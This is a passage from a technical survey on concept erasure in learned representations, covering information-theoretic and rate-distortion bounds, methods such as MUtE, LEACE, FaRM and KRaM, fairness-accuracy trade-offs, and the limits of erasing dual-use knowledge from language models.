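INLP and LEACE, which remove only what linear probes can use, kept a lot of information but leaked the concept, as did a solver built for the privacy funnel. FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to remove nonlinear traces as well, leaked little but lost much of the other information. The perfect erasure functions leaked nothing in any test, but they reached the bound only when the groups had equal distributions. The shortfall in the other cases comes from the choice of Q, although the paper describes it as expected. The researchers maximise a quantity over Q, and that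 quantity reaches its highest possible value when Q is the distribution of bar segments.

These tests favour the new method, because the researchers supplied it with the true probabilities. With real embeddings, they had to estimate the probabilities from samples. They erased gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Leakage was clearly lower than with the earlier methods, but utility, measured by reconstruction error, was similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and the funnel solver. Toxicity scores from the erased comment embeddings also depended less on religion, with a small rise in error. The large gain in kept information has appeared only where the probabilities were known.

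### MUtE: smooth maps for continuous vectors

Embedding coordinates vary continuously, so a finite list of points is an awkward way to describe them. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) replaces the point-by-point matching with one smooth, invertible map per group, which reshapes that group's distribution to match the others. In a continuous distribution, no single point has positive probability, so a fixed map can turn one such distribution into another and the edit needs no randomness.

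The method does need to know which map to use. Saillenfest assumes that every group can produce vectors anywhere in the space, so the groups overlap. Yet the theory relies on an oracle that reads the concept from each vector without error. Saillenfest acknowledges this idealisation and justifies it by how accurately probes read many concepts from modern embeddings. The practical version uses a trained classifier instead.

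Each round of the method rotates all the vectors together, then reshapes every coordinate, separately for each group, so that it follows a standard bell curve. After 70 to 150 rounds on the real datasets, the groups' distributions roughly coincide. The method fits the reshaping functions using the true concept labels, but it reshapes each vector with the functions for the group that the classifier predicts.

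A misread vector goes through the wrong curves. Saillenfest measures progress by how much closer each round brings group i to the bell curve, and subtracts a penalty for misreadings:

E_i = average over group i of Σ_d log [ p_{i,d}(x_d) / p_{k,d}(x_d) ].

Here k is the predicted group, and p_{i,d} is the density of group i along coordinate d after the rotation. Vectors whose group the classifier predicts correctly contribute zero. The penalty becomes infinite if a vector falls where the predicted group has an estimated density of zero, so Saillenfest sets a minimum density of 10⁻¹⁰. This limits the penalty to roughly the error rate times the number of coordinates times 23 nats. With 768 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 180 nats, so the penalty is finite but could still be large.

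The formula also omits the uncertainty about which map produced a given output, because it assumes that misread vectors never land in the same place as correctly read ones. This missing term is at most 1 bit for a two-valued concept. Suppose the groups are two bell curves of standard deviation 1 with centres 3 apart, and the classifier divides them at the midpoint. The formula then gives a penalty of about −0.09 nats, which would mean that misreading helped, even though the correct map would already have produced a perfect bell curve.

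On the biographies, Saillenfest reports that MUtE reduced a gender probe's accuracy to 53%, about what always guessing the more common gender would achieve, while occupation accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. FaRM and KRaM reduced occupation accuracy to 55% and 51%. On tweets, with dialect as the concept and sentiment as the task, MUtE did slightly worse than both.

### Learning the edit with a conditional autoencoder

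*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) turns the condition H(X|A,Z) = 0 into a training objective. One neural network, the encoder, converts X into Z, and another, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct X from Z and the true concept value. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on statistical dependence between Z and A. Because the decoder is given the concept value, the encoder does not need to store it in Z.

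When Z is independent of A, the edit falls short of the bound by exactly H(X|A,Z) bits. Perfect reconstruction of X from A and Z makes this shortfall zero, so I(X;Z) = H(X|A). The theorem describes a network that meets both conditions exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

Simai and colleagues also assume that X combines the concept with other content W, that W is independent of A, and that each combination gives a different X. For finite sets, this amounts to assuming that the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, since every group is then a relabelled copy of W. The unequal four-point example violates this assumption, and no fixed encoder could satisfy both conditions there, though a random one could.

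To test what happens when W does depend on the concept, the researchers simulated a W with three independent, normally distributed coordinates. They added noise to the first coordinate and divided the resulting score into four equal classes, which served as the concept. The parameter α controlled the dependence between W and the concept, from none at α = 0 to complete at α = 1, where the first coordinate determined the class. A fixed random network combined W and the class into a 16-dimensional X, and the encoder compressed X to four dimensions.

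At every setting, a probe on Z identified the class correctly about 25% of the time, which is chance. The two coordinates unrelated to the concept stayed almost perfectly recoverable. The first became gradually harder to recover as α rose, though most of it remained recoverable up to α = 0.5. This roughly matches the theory, since the first coordinate and the score share only 0.21 bits at α = 0.5. The simulation is a favourable case because three of the 16 numbers in X were exact copies of W, which left the encoder little to disentangle. A language model mixes its content much more thoroughly. On real embeddings, the paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and leakage than earlier methods achieved.

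### The bound allows scrambled vectors

These results don't specify which vectors should share an output, and the two ways of merging the four points showed that this choice can determine whether a task is still possible. If two groups each contain n equally likely vectors, there are n! ways to pair them up, and every one leaks nothing and keeps H(X|A) bits. Suppose the concept is gender, and half the biographies for each gender are of surgeons and half are of poets. Pairing surgeons with surgeons preserves occupation perfectly. Random pairing puts a surgeon with a poet about half the time, and even an ideal classifier can then only guess, so its accuracy on occupation falls to 75%. A real classifier would do worse, because random pairing also scatters vectors that used to be close together, and the later layers of a language model would have similar trouble.

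With continuous vectors, the count of bits is even less informative. Rassouli and Gündüz consider a number X spread evenly between 0 and 1 under one value of the concept, and between 0 and 2 under the other. Releasing only the part after the decimal point reveals nothing about the concept and keeps an unlimited number of bits, because the decimals can go on forever. But the recipient can't tell 0.3 from 1.3. If both concept values are equally common, seeing the released part lowers the average squared error of the best guess at X only from 0.27 to 0.19, and no perfect edit can do better.

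Saillenfest notes that infinitely many maps satisfy the theory and that some distort the space arbitrarily, and proposes pairing vectors that differ by a constant shift, since language models often represent a concept as a direction. MUtE's first round produces roughly this pairing by moving the centre of every group to the same place. Part of the geometry survives. Similarity between erased GloVe vectors correlated with human judgements of word similarity at 0.71, compared with 0.70 before erasure, 0.53 for FaRM and 0.33 for KRaM. Yet only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours remained the same. Some of that change is desirable, because words can be neighbours due to gender, but a task that depends on fine distinctions could still suffer.

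Simai and colleagues prove that if no relabelling of W leaves its distribution unchanged, the ideal encoder must give the same Z to vectors that differ only in the concept. Equally likely points violate this condition, and so does the bell-shaped W in their own simulation, whose distribution is unchanged by any rotation. The decoder in that simulation still converted vectors from one class to another accurately, with a squared error of 0.011 at α = 0, compared with 1.53 for leaving them unchanged. Because the theorem does not apply there, something else must have produced a sensible pairing of vectors across classes, perhaps the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions.

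Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, show how little distortion a model tolerates. The researchers replaced its final-layer vectors with decoded ones while it generated text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept caused the same collapse, so the damage came from reconstruction error. A version with a 2,048-dimensional Z, trained on more positions in each prompt, reduced perplexity to 10.9. Keeping the original vector and adding only the decoder's estimate of the change in concept reduced it to 3.8, but the guarantee of zero leakage no longer applies because the original vector is still present.

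## What a task must lose when it depends on the concept

Perfectly erasing a concept A from a representation X removes at least I(X;A) bits of information, but a single task Y may not require those bits. The minimum loss on Y depends on how much information Y and A share. If they are unrelated, erasure need not cause any loss on the task.

### The minimum rise in log-loss

Let Z be an edited representation that is independent of A. Z tells us at least as much about A and Y together as it does about Y alone, so

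I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A,Y) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) = I(Z;Y|A).

The edit computes Z from X alone, so the data processing inequality also holds within each concept group, and I(Z;Y|A) ≤ I(X;Y|A). Putting the two steps together,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y|A).

In words, the edit keeps at most the information that X would give about the task to someone who already knew the concept.

The lowest achievable log-loss rises by I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), which is therefore at least I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|A). To simplify this, split the information that X and A together hold about Y in two different orders:

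I(X;Y) + I(A;Y|X) = I(A;Y) + I(X;Y|A).

The rise in log-loss is then at least I(A;Y) − I(A;Y|X). The second term is zero when Y and A are linked only through X, which is always the case if X determines either of them. The minimum rise is then I(A;Y). In other cases, the second term is needed because an edit can't remove information that X never contained. If we allow a leakage of ε bits, the first line of the derivation gains ε, and the minimum rise falls by ε.

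### The minimum number of mistakes

Many users care more about error rates than log-loss. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound on error rates for a task whose answer Y is 0 or 1 and a concept with two groups. If a classifier predicts 1 equally often in both groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Any classifier that uses only a perfectly erased Z meets this condition.

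The proof is short. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, and let r be the share of each group for which the classifier predicts 1. If r is greater than p₀, at least r − p₀ of the first group must wrongly receive a 1. If r is smaller, at least p₀ − r must wrongly receive a 0. The first group's error rate is therefore at least |r − p₀|, and the second group's is at least |r − p₁|. Hence

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |r − p₀| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

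because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r can't be shorter than going directly.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. The overall error rate can be much lower, since a classifier can concentrate its mistakes in the smaller group. If the classifier predicts 1 more often in one group than in the other, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by that difference.

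Zhao and Gordon tested this on census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000. In the records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. They trained a network to predict income and penalized it when a second network correctly predicted gender from its features. The last column of the table is 19.7 minus the gap that remained between predictions for men and women.

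| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference in how often it predicts 1 | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

The theorem sets a minimum for total error, including mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. The ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7% that equal treatment requires, so the bound didn't force any further loss. A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in predictions and raised overall error by 0.9 points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error with almost no further benefit. This looks like a failure of the training method, since the theoretical minimum hardly changed.

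*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar bound for numerical tasks. If ρ is the correlation between A and Y, the average squared error after erasure is at least ρ² times the variance of Y. This is because a prediction made from Z is uncorrelated with A, so all the covariance between Y and A remains in the prediction error. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves at least a quarter of Y's variance unexplained.

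### A task that matches the concept 90% of the time

Suppose A is a fair coin toss, Y equals A 90% of the time whichever way the coin lands, and X = (A, Y). Without editing, the task has no errors and a log-loss of zero. Deleting A from X wouldn't erase the concept, because Y still predicts A with 90% accuracy.

Here H(Y) = 1 and H(Y|A) = 0.47, so I(A;Y) = 0.53. Perfect erasure therefore raises the log-loss by at least 0.53 bits and leaves at most 0.47 bits of information about the task. The base rates in the two groups are 10% and 90%, so the groups' error rates add up to at least 80%. Because the groups are equally large, the average error is at least 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

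The bar construction used earlier for unequal groups gives an edit that reaches this error rate. The edit releases Y when Y differs from A. When the two are equal, it releases Y with probability 1/9 and a blank otherwise.

| Release | Probability if A = 0 | Probability if A = 1 | What it reveals about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Y is 1 |
| Blank | 0.8 | 0.8 | Y equals A, so 0 and 1 are equally likely |
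| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Y is 0 |

The probabilities are the same for both values of A, so the release reveals nothing about the concept. The recipient knows the answer 20% of the time and has to guess the other 80%, which gives an error rate of exactly 40%. But the log-loss is 0.8 bits, so the edit keeps only 0.2 of the 0.47 bits that the information bound allows.

No other edit does better. Zhao and colleagues proved that when A and Y each have two values and X determines both, the most that a perfect edit can keep is

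H(Y) − Δ · H(A),

where Δ is the gap between the base rates. In this example that is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits. To see why, add independent random noise to Z until Z and A together determine Y, which can't reduce what Z reveals about Y. For any given value of Z, the answer then either stays the same for both values of A or changes with A. If it changes, Y is exactly as uncertain as A, because Z reveals nothing about A. This must happen with probability at least Δ, or the base rates couldn't differ by that much.

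An identity that Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, use in their proofs shows where the other 0.27 bits went. For any release with zero leakage,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) − I(Z;A|Y).

The middle term is zero here because the release and the concept together determine the answer. The last term is 0.27 bits. Someone who already knows Y and receives a blank learns A, so part of the release describes how Y and A are related, which doesn't help predict Y.

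The shortfall matters less for larger tasks. Zamani and colleagues apply Li and El Gamal's guarantee with Y in place of X, for an editor that has access to both A and Y. Under this guarantee, if a task shares 100 bits with the concept, the minimum loss is between 100 and 111 bits.

In the census data, I(A;Y) is 0.037 bits, but the exact formula gives a loss of 0.18 bits, about five times as much. The formula assumes that the other census answers determine a person's income, which they don't. Zhao and colleagues classify all four methods they tested on these data as suboptimal because the results fall short of what the theory permits. Some or all of that shortfall could be due to information about income that the census never collected.

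For the task to remain perfect, Z must determine Y. Z then contains at least as much information about A as Y does, so the leakage is at least I(A;Y). Releasing Y alone achieves this minimum, which is 0.53 bits in the example.

### When the task is the concept, and when it only uses it

If the task label Y is the concept A itself, then I(A;Y) = H(Y), and perfect erasure removes all information about the task. The base rate of Y = 1 is 0% in one group and 100% in the other, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 100%. Always predicting 1 reaches this minimum, because it is wrong for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

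The opposite extreme is a task that uses the concept but is independent of it. Let A and B be separate fair coin tosses, with X = (A, B), and let Y = A XOR B, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. Knowing A alone doesn't help predict Y, so I(A;Y) = 0 and the base rates are equal. Both bounds therefore allow A to be erased without any loss on the task.

Whether an engineer achieves this depends on the edit. The obvious edit deletes A and releases B, but B alone doesn't help predict Y either, so the edit ruins the task. Releasing A XOR B instead preserves full task performance and still reveals nothing about A. Both edits leak and keep the same amount of information, as with the two ways of merging the four points. Deleting the coordinates that store a concept can therefore cause a large, avoidable loss in task performance.

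Removing A without reducing task performance is safe only if the recipient has no other source of information. Anyone who knows B can combine it with A XOR B and recover A exactly. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in practice, when filtered models used dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

### What dual use means in bits

Dual-use knowledge, such as expert virology, serves both harmful and benign purposes. Let A be the answers to a set of harmful questions and Y the answers to a set of benign ones. The mutual information I(A;Y), in bits, measures how dual-use the knowledge is.

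Suppose a model knows 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, with yes and no equally likely for each. The harmful task needs 100 of these facts and the benign task needs 300, including 40 that the harmful task also needs. Erasing the harmful task's facts removes 100 bits from the representation, but the benign task needs only 40 of them. The model can still answer 260 of the benign questions and has to guess the other 40, so its expected accuracy on the benign task falls from 100% to about 93%.

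In this case the information bound is exact. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* shows more generally that an edit can keep all H(Y|A) bits when everything the two tasks share is a common part that can be worked out from either one alone. The 40 facts form such a part. Two coins that match 90% of the time have no common part, and erasure there loses 0.8 bits instead of 0.53. Dual-use knowledge could take either form. A benign question might require the same fact as a harmful one, or the two answers might only tend to match, as with similar questions about two related viruses. In the second case, erasure can lose more than I(A;Y) bits.

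Testing benign tasks one at a time can also miss dual use. If a harmful answer is the XOR of two independent benign answers, neither benign answer alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. Perfect erasure of the harmful answer could therefore preserve either benign answer, but not both.

### Why nobody can compute this for a language model

Computing the bound requires I(A;Y), which depends on the probability of every combination of harmful and benign answers. It also requires I(A;Y|X), which shows whether A and Y are linked only through what the model represents.

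The first difficulty is deciding what is random. A person's gender varies between biographies, so it has nonzero entropy. A fact about a virus doesn't vary, so its entropy is zero unless we measure the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know it. The example with 1,000 facts assumed such a person, for whom every fact was an independent coin toss. Nobody has a realistic version of that distribution for all of virology, or an agreed definition of where the hazardous part begins.

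More data would not solve this. Asoodeh and Calmon report that the error in an estimate of mutual information shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/√n, where n is the number of samples. But each sample would have to be a fresh draw of the harmful and benign answers, and we have only one draw because the facts are fixed. Adding exam questions only gives us more samples of the questions we might ask.

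A lower bound on I(A;Y) is easier to obtain when the concept and the task both label the same inputs. For their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, topic and toxicity share at least 0.14 bits of information. If an edit leaves the topic fully readable, toxicity can still be predicted with at least 71.4% accuracy.

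The base-rate argument also applies to tasks with more than two answers if the gap is replaced by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of answers. Here that distance is at least 0.43, so a classifier working from vectors that contain no information about toxicity must get at least 21% of the topics wrong on average. The researchers' topic probe was already wrong 48% of the time on unedited vectors. As in the census test, the bound is correct but too weak to predict that removing the concept would add errors.

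### If the labels are biased

All these bounds measure performance against the recorded value of Y, which critics of research on fairness and accuracy say may be unfair. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if labels encode past unfairness, the supposed trade-off is a tautology because it sets fairness against unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) also calls the trade-off false, because researchers measure accuracy on data they assume to be biased.

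A small example shows where the objection holds. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are qualified for a job, but the records wrongly list a fifth of the qualified people in the second group as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, so by the theorem the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10%. A classifier that correctly identifies who is qualified reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 0% in the first group and 10% in the second when measured against the records, and all of those errors come from mistakes in the records.

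*ABCFair* (2024) adds experimental support. It compared fairness methods on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels, training the models on the biased ones. Greater fairness reduced accuracy on the biased test labels but increased it on the unbiased ones. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which holds for whichever label we choose as Y. If the correct labels have equal base rates across groups, the minimum error is zero. If the base rates still differ, the bound applies to that difference. The objection is much weaker for hazardous knowledge. An answer key for a virology exam may contain errors, but when a benign question and a harmful one depend on the same fact, correcting the key doesn't remove the overlap.

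## How far representations must move

The bounds so far are on bits or on mistakes on a known task, not on how far an edit moves the vectors. That distance matters when a model's later layers have to use the edited vectors. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for data compression, provides bounds on it.

### The fewest bits for a permitted error

Compressing a photograph into a small file usually changes it a little. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits per item that keep the average error at or below D:

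R(D) = min I(Z;X), over all edits with E[d(X,Z)] ≤ D.

Here d(x,z) is any chosen measure of the difference between an original x and its replacement z. Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2011), in *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases*, explain the formula as a covering problem. To compress n items together, someone prepares a list of 2^(nR) standard versions and sends the index of one that is close to the original. R(D) is the smallest R at which, for large n, the list contains a close enough version of almost any original likely to occur. For a fair coin with 11% errors allowed, R(D) is half a bit per toss. For a normal distribution with variance σ² and squared error as the measure, it is ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit divides the squared error by four.

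Compression tries to make I(Z;X) small, while concept erasure tries to keep it large. The function still gives a bound on erasure. An edit with distortion of at most D keeps at least R(D) bits, and at most H(X|A) of them can be free of the concept, so

I(Z;A) ≥ R(D) − H(X|A).

*SoFaiR* (2022) describes the curve of least leakage in the same way, as the rate-distortion curve shifted downwards, provided the permitted distortion is small.

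The bound can be loose. Each of the four equally likely points in the earlier example can be written as two binary digits, one for its group and one for its place in the group, with distortion measured as the number of wrong digits. The bound then allows zero leakage at an average of 0.22 wrong digits. The true minimum is 0.5, because an edit that reveals nothing about the group can get the group digit right only half the time.

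### Adding a secret

Yamamoto closed this gap in 1983 by including the secret in the problem. His rate-distortion-equivocation problem is to find which combinations of bits sent, distortion, and equivocation are possible. Equivocation, H(A|Z), is the recipient's remaining uncertainty about the secret. Since I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z), maximizing equivocation at a given distortion also minimizes leakage. This is the privacy funnel with distance in place of kept information.

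Sankar and colleagues apply the problem to databases in which some columns, such as gender and weight, are public and others, such as cancer and income, are private. They point out that the most compact release is generally not the most private. In the example of the four points, if half a digit may be wrong on average, the most compact code spreads the errors evenly over both digits, which takes 0.38 bits and leaks 0.19 bits about the group. The most private code puts all the errors in the group digit and releases the other exactly, which takes a full bit but leaks nothing about the group.

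Sankar and colleagues also cover recipients who have outside information W. Their remaining uncertainty about A is then H(A|Z,W), which can be much lower than H(A|Z), as it was for the recipient who could combine A XOR B with B.

### Unlearning as a form of compression

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, treat the removal of a feature as a generalisation of rate-distortion. Their edit sees the concept as well as the representation, so Z = f(X,A), and it minimises

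(1 − λ) · C(Y; Z, A) + λ · I(Z;A).

C is a loss on the task, and λ sets how heavily leakage counts. If the task is to reproduce X and the information to forget is also X, then C becomes the distortion, the leakage becomes I(Z;X), and minimising their weighted sum is the rate-distortion problem. Compression therefore discards all information about X that isn't needed to stay within the permitted error. Feature unlearning narrows the information to be forgotten from X to A.

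One of their theorems uses Pinsker's inequality, as the earlier guarantee against snoops did, to show that small leakage limits how different the groups can look. If the leakage is ε nats, the total variation distance between the distribution of one group's edited vectors and that of all edited vectors is on average at most √(ε/2), or 0.1 when ε = 0.02. The theorem does not bound how much capability the edit destroys.

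Another theorem does concern usefulness. It identifies the best zero-leakage edits for every task at once, under several measures. But C measures usefulness to somebody who already knows A. In bits, that is

I(Y;Z,A) = I(A;Y) + I(Y;Z|A),

and the first term is the same whatever the edit does. The measure therefore never charges an edit for information about the task that came from the concept, which is the loss that the task bounds describe. If the task is the concept itself, a constant Z gets a perfect score.

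The best edit they construct moves every group onto a shared distribution called the Wasserstein barycentre. By their theorem, any other zero-leakage edit does equally well if someone who knows A can reverse it, even if the edit scrambles the vectors. The barycentre is preferable to a scramble only if it matters how far the vectors move.

### Equal means defeat linear probes

How far the vectors must move depends on how strong the guarantee is. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) considers only protection against linear probes. It proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, under log-loss or any other convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same average vector.

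One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that, under a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If every group has the same average vector, the probe therefore can't do better than it would if given that vector every time. The other half shows that if the averages differ, giving the probe a small weight along the difference lowers its log-loss.

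The word "convex" matters here because a simple threshold can still distinguish groups whose averages are equal. Suppose every vector in one group is 0, while those in the other are −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But if the groups are equally common, a rule that assigns everything below −0.5 to the second group is right 95% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks pairs of examples.

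An affine edit, r(x) = Px + b, equalises the averages if P sends every difference between them to zero. Many choices of P do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. For two groups whose averages differ by v, with overall average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

r(x) = x − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v].

The first bracket is a linear score for how strongly x indicates one group over the other, and the edit shifts x along v in proportion to that score. Belrose and colleagues prove that this edit is the smallest under every distance that comes from an inner product, so the engineer needn't choose among them.

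LEACE often differs from deleting a direction. Suppose the first coordinate is the group label (±1) plus noise with variance 4, and the second coordinate is a copy of the noise. Setting the first coordinate to zero moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 5. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second, which reduces the average squared distance to 1. Both edits keep exactly the same information, the noise, and differ only in where they put the vectors.

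Protection against nonlinear probes is harder to achieve. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can provide it in general without destroying useful content, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data was generated. A concept could be encrypted in the representation, and they suspect that erasing it would then be at least as hard as reading it.

### Full independence and the barycentre

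If the edit may use the label, full independence also has an exact minimum distance. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average squared movement that turns one into the other. An edit that makes Z independent of A gives every group the same distribution, Q, so each group must move at least its Wasserstein distance to Q. The cheapest Q is the barycentre, the distribution with the lowest average squared distance from the groups. The total can't be less than

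min over Q of Σₐ P(A = a) · W²(Pₐ, Q),

where Pₐ is the distribution of group a.

Two papers established this for fair prediction, where X is a single number such as a predicted salary. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) proved the lower bound and showed that an edit reaches it when each group's distribution has a density. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proved an equivalent result and described the edit in terms of ranks. If a candidate's predicted salary is at the 70th percentile of their own group, the edit replaces it with the average of each group's 70th-percentile predicted salary, weighted by group size.

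### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose two equally common groups are normally distributed, the first with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 1 and standard deviation 2.

If the edit can use the label, subtracting each group's mean equalises the means with the least movement. Every point moves by exactly 1. Linear probes now fail, but the second group is still more spread out, so a probe that assigns points within 1.36 of zero to the first group, and the rest to the second, is right about 66% of the time.

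For full independence, the spreads must match as well. The squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves is the squared difference in their means plus the squared difference in their standard deviations. The barycentre has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, so each group's squared distance to it is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A point one standard deviation above its group's mean moves to 1.5, from 0 in the first group and from 3 in the second.

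To hide the label, an affine edit must make the two means equal. It sends them to b − P and b + P, which are equal only if P = 0, so it must replace every point with the same constant. The best constant is 0, and the mean squared distance the points move is then the full variance of X, (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.

A curved edit can move representations somewhat less than an affine one. For two equally common groups, the minimum mean squared distance needed to equalise the means without using the label is the minimum with the label divided by R², the share of the variation in the concept that X can predict. For affine edits, R² comes from linear regression and is 1/3.5 in this example. For edits of any shape, it comes from the best possible predictor and is about 0.37.

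| Guarantee | What the edit may use | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means | The label and X | 1 |
| Full independence | The label and X | 1.25 |
| Equal means | Any function of X | About 2.7 |
| Equal means | An affine function of X | 3.5 |

Without access to the label, the smallest change that achieves full independence is between 2.7 and 3.5. It is at least 2.7 because full independence is at least as demanding as equal means, and at most 3.5 because mapping every representation to a constant achieves it.

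In this example, editing without the label increases the mean squared change far more than strengthening the guarantee does, because X predicts the group so poorly. In an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, linear regression might explain 90% of the variation in gender, and the mean squared change from the LEACE edit would then be only 11% larger than from subtracting the true group means. But an edit that uses the label needs the correct one for every new input, and a company that receives a biography without a stated gender would have to guess.

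### Coding rates as training objectives

FaRM and KRaM, two of the nonlinear methods compared earlier, also borrow from rate-distortion theory. Both use a formula for the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a fixed precision. Stack n edited vectors, each with d coordinates, as the rows of a matrix Z. The coding rate at precision δ is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nδ²) ZᵀZ).

If the average vector is zero, ZᵀZ/n is the covariance matrix, and the determinant is a product with one factor for each independent direction in which the vectors vary. The rate therefore measures roughly how much volume the vectors fill. For a single coordinate with variance σ², the rate is ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ²), which is close to the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian when δ is small.

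*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduced FaRM, which trains a neural network to maximise the average coding rate within each concept group plus the coding rate of all the vectors together. The first term pushes members of the same group apart until, ideally, they mix with members of other groups, and the second discourages the network from discarding other information. Because stretching the vectors would raise both terms, FaRM fixes their length. For a particular task, it adds a task loss and subtracts the overall rate instead of adding it, to squeeze the groups together. Without the task loss, that version collapses the vectors and loses most of their information.

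KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, extends the method to concepts such as age that don't come in separate groups. It builds a matrix K whose entries are large for pairs of examples with similar concept values, and multiplies the matrix of similarities between vectors, ZZᵀ, by K entry by entry:

R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nδ²) ZZᵀ ⊙ K).

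Training maximises R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|, where b is the coding rate of the original vectors. The penalty keeps the total volume of the vectors roughly constant. If the volume could grow freely, the groups could spread out and still be separated by a curved boundary. If it shrank too far, the vectors would become nearly identical and useless.

These formulas are training objectives, not lower bounds on the capability lost to erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on R(Z|K), but those bounds limit the training score, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the concept is erased or that the representation stays useful. For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one group and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. The coding rate depends only on averages of squares and products, so it is the same for each group and for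 the two combined. A probe that checks whether the value is exactly 1 or −1 can still identify the group every time.

The volume term has a similar weakness, since random noise with the right spread would have the same coding rate as the original vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore check separately how many of each vector's nearest neighbours remain nearest neighbours after the edit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that such methods are not theoretically guaranteed to erase a concept perfectly or to keep as much information as possible.

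### Does a small movement mean a small loss?

Le Gouic and colleagues note that in fair prediction, if X is the best possible prediction of Y and the loss is squared error, replacing X with Z raises the average loss by exactly the average squared distance between X and Z. If the salary predictions in the worked example were the best possible, full independence would add 1.25 to the mean squared error.

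The distance a model's internal vectors move does not determine how much performance is lost. A task might depend entirely on a coordinate with a variance of 0.01, and deleting that coordinate would ruin performance on the task while hardly moving the vectors. Experiments with LEACE have had mixed results.

In the favourable case, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from vectors that BERT, a language model from Google, computed for the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The edit was small, and logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier to the edited vectors raised it to 78.1%, so part of the loss came from the vectors having moved rather than from missing information.

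In the unfavourable case, they removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. At each layer they used LEACE, so no affine edit with the same guarantee could have moved that layer's vectors less. The model's loss still rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token would score 2.90, so the edit removed nearly half of the model's gain from using context. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left the loss at 0.69. This control did not match the distance moved, but the most likely explanation is that predicting the next word depends heavily on grammar, whereas occupation depends only weakly on gender.

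How far representations move matters when the later layers stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues repeated the LLaMA experiment with SAL, an older method that deletes the same directions from a given set of vectors but does not account for correlations between coordinates when moving the vectors. The loss rose to 3.24 bits per byte, worse than that of a predictor that ignores context.

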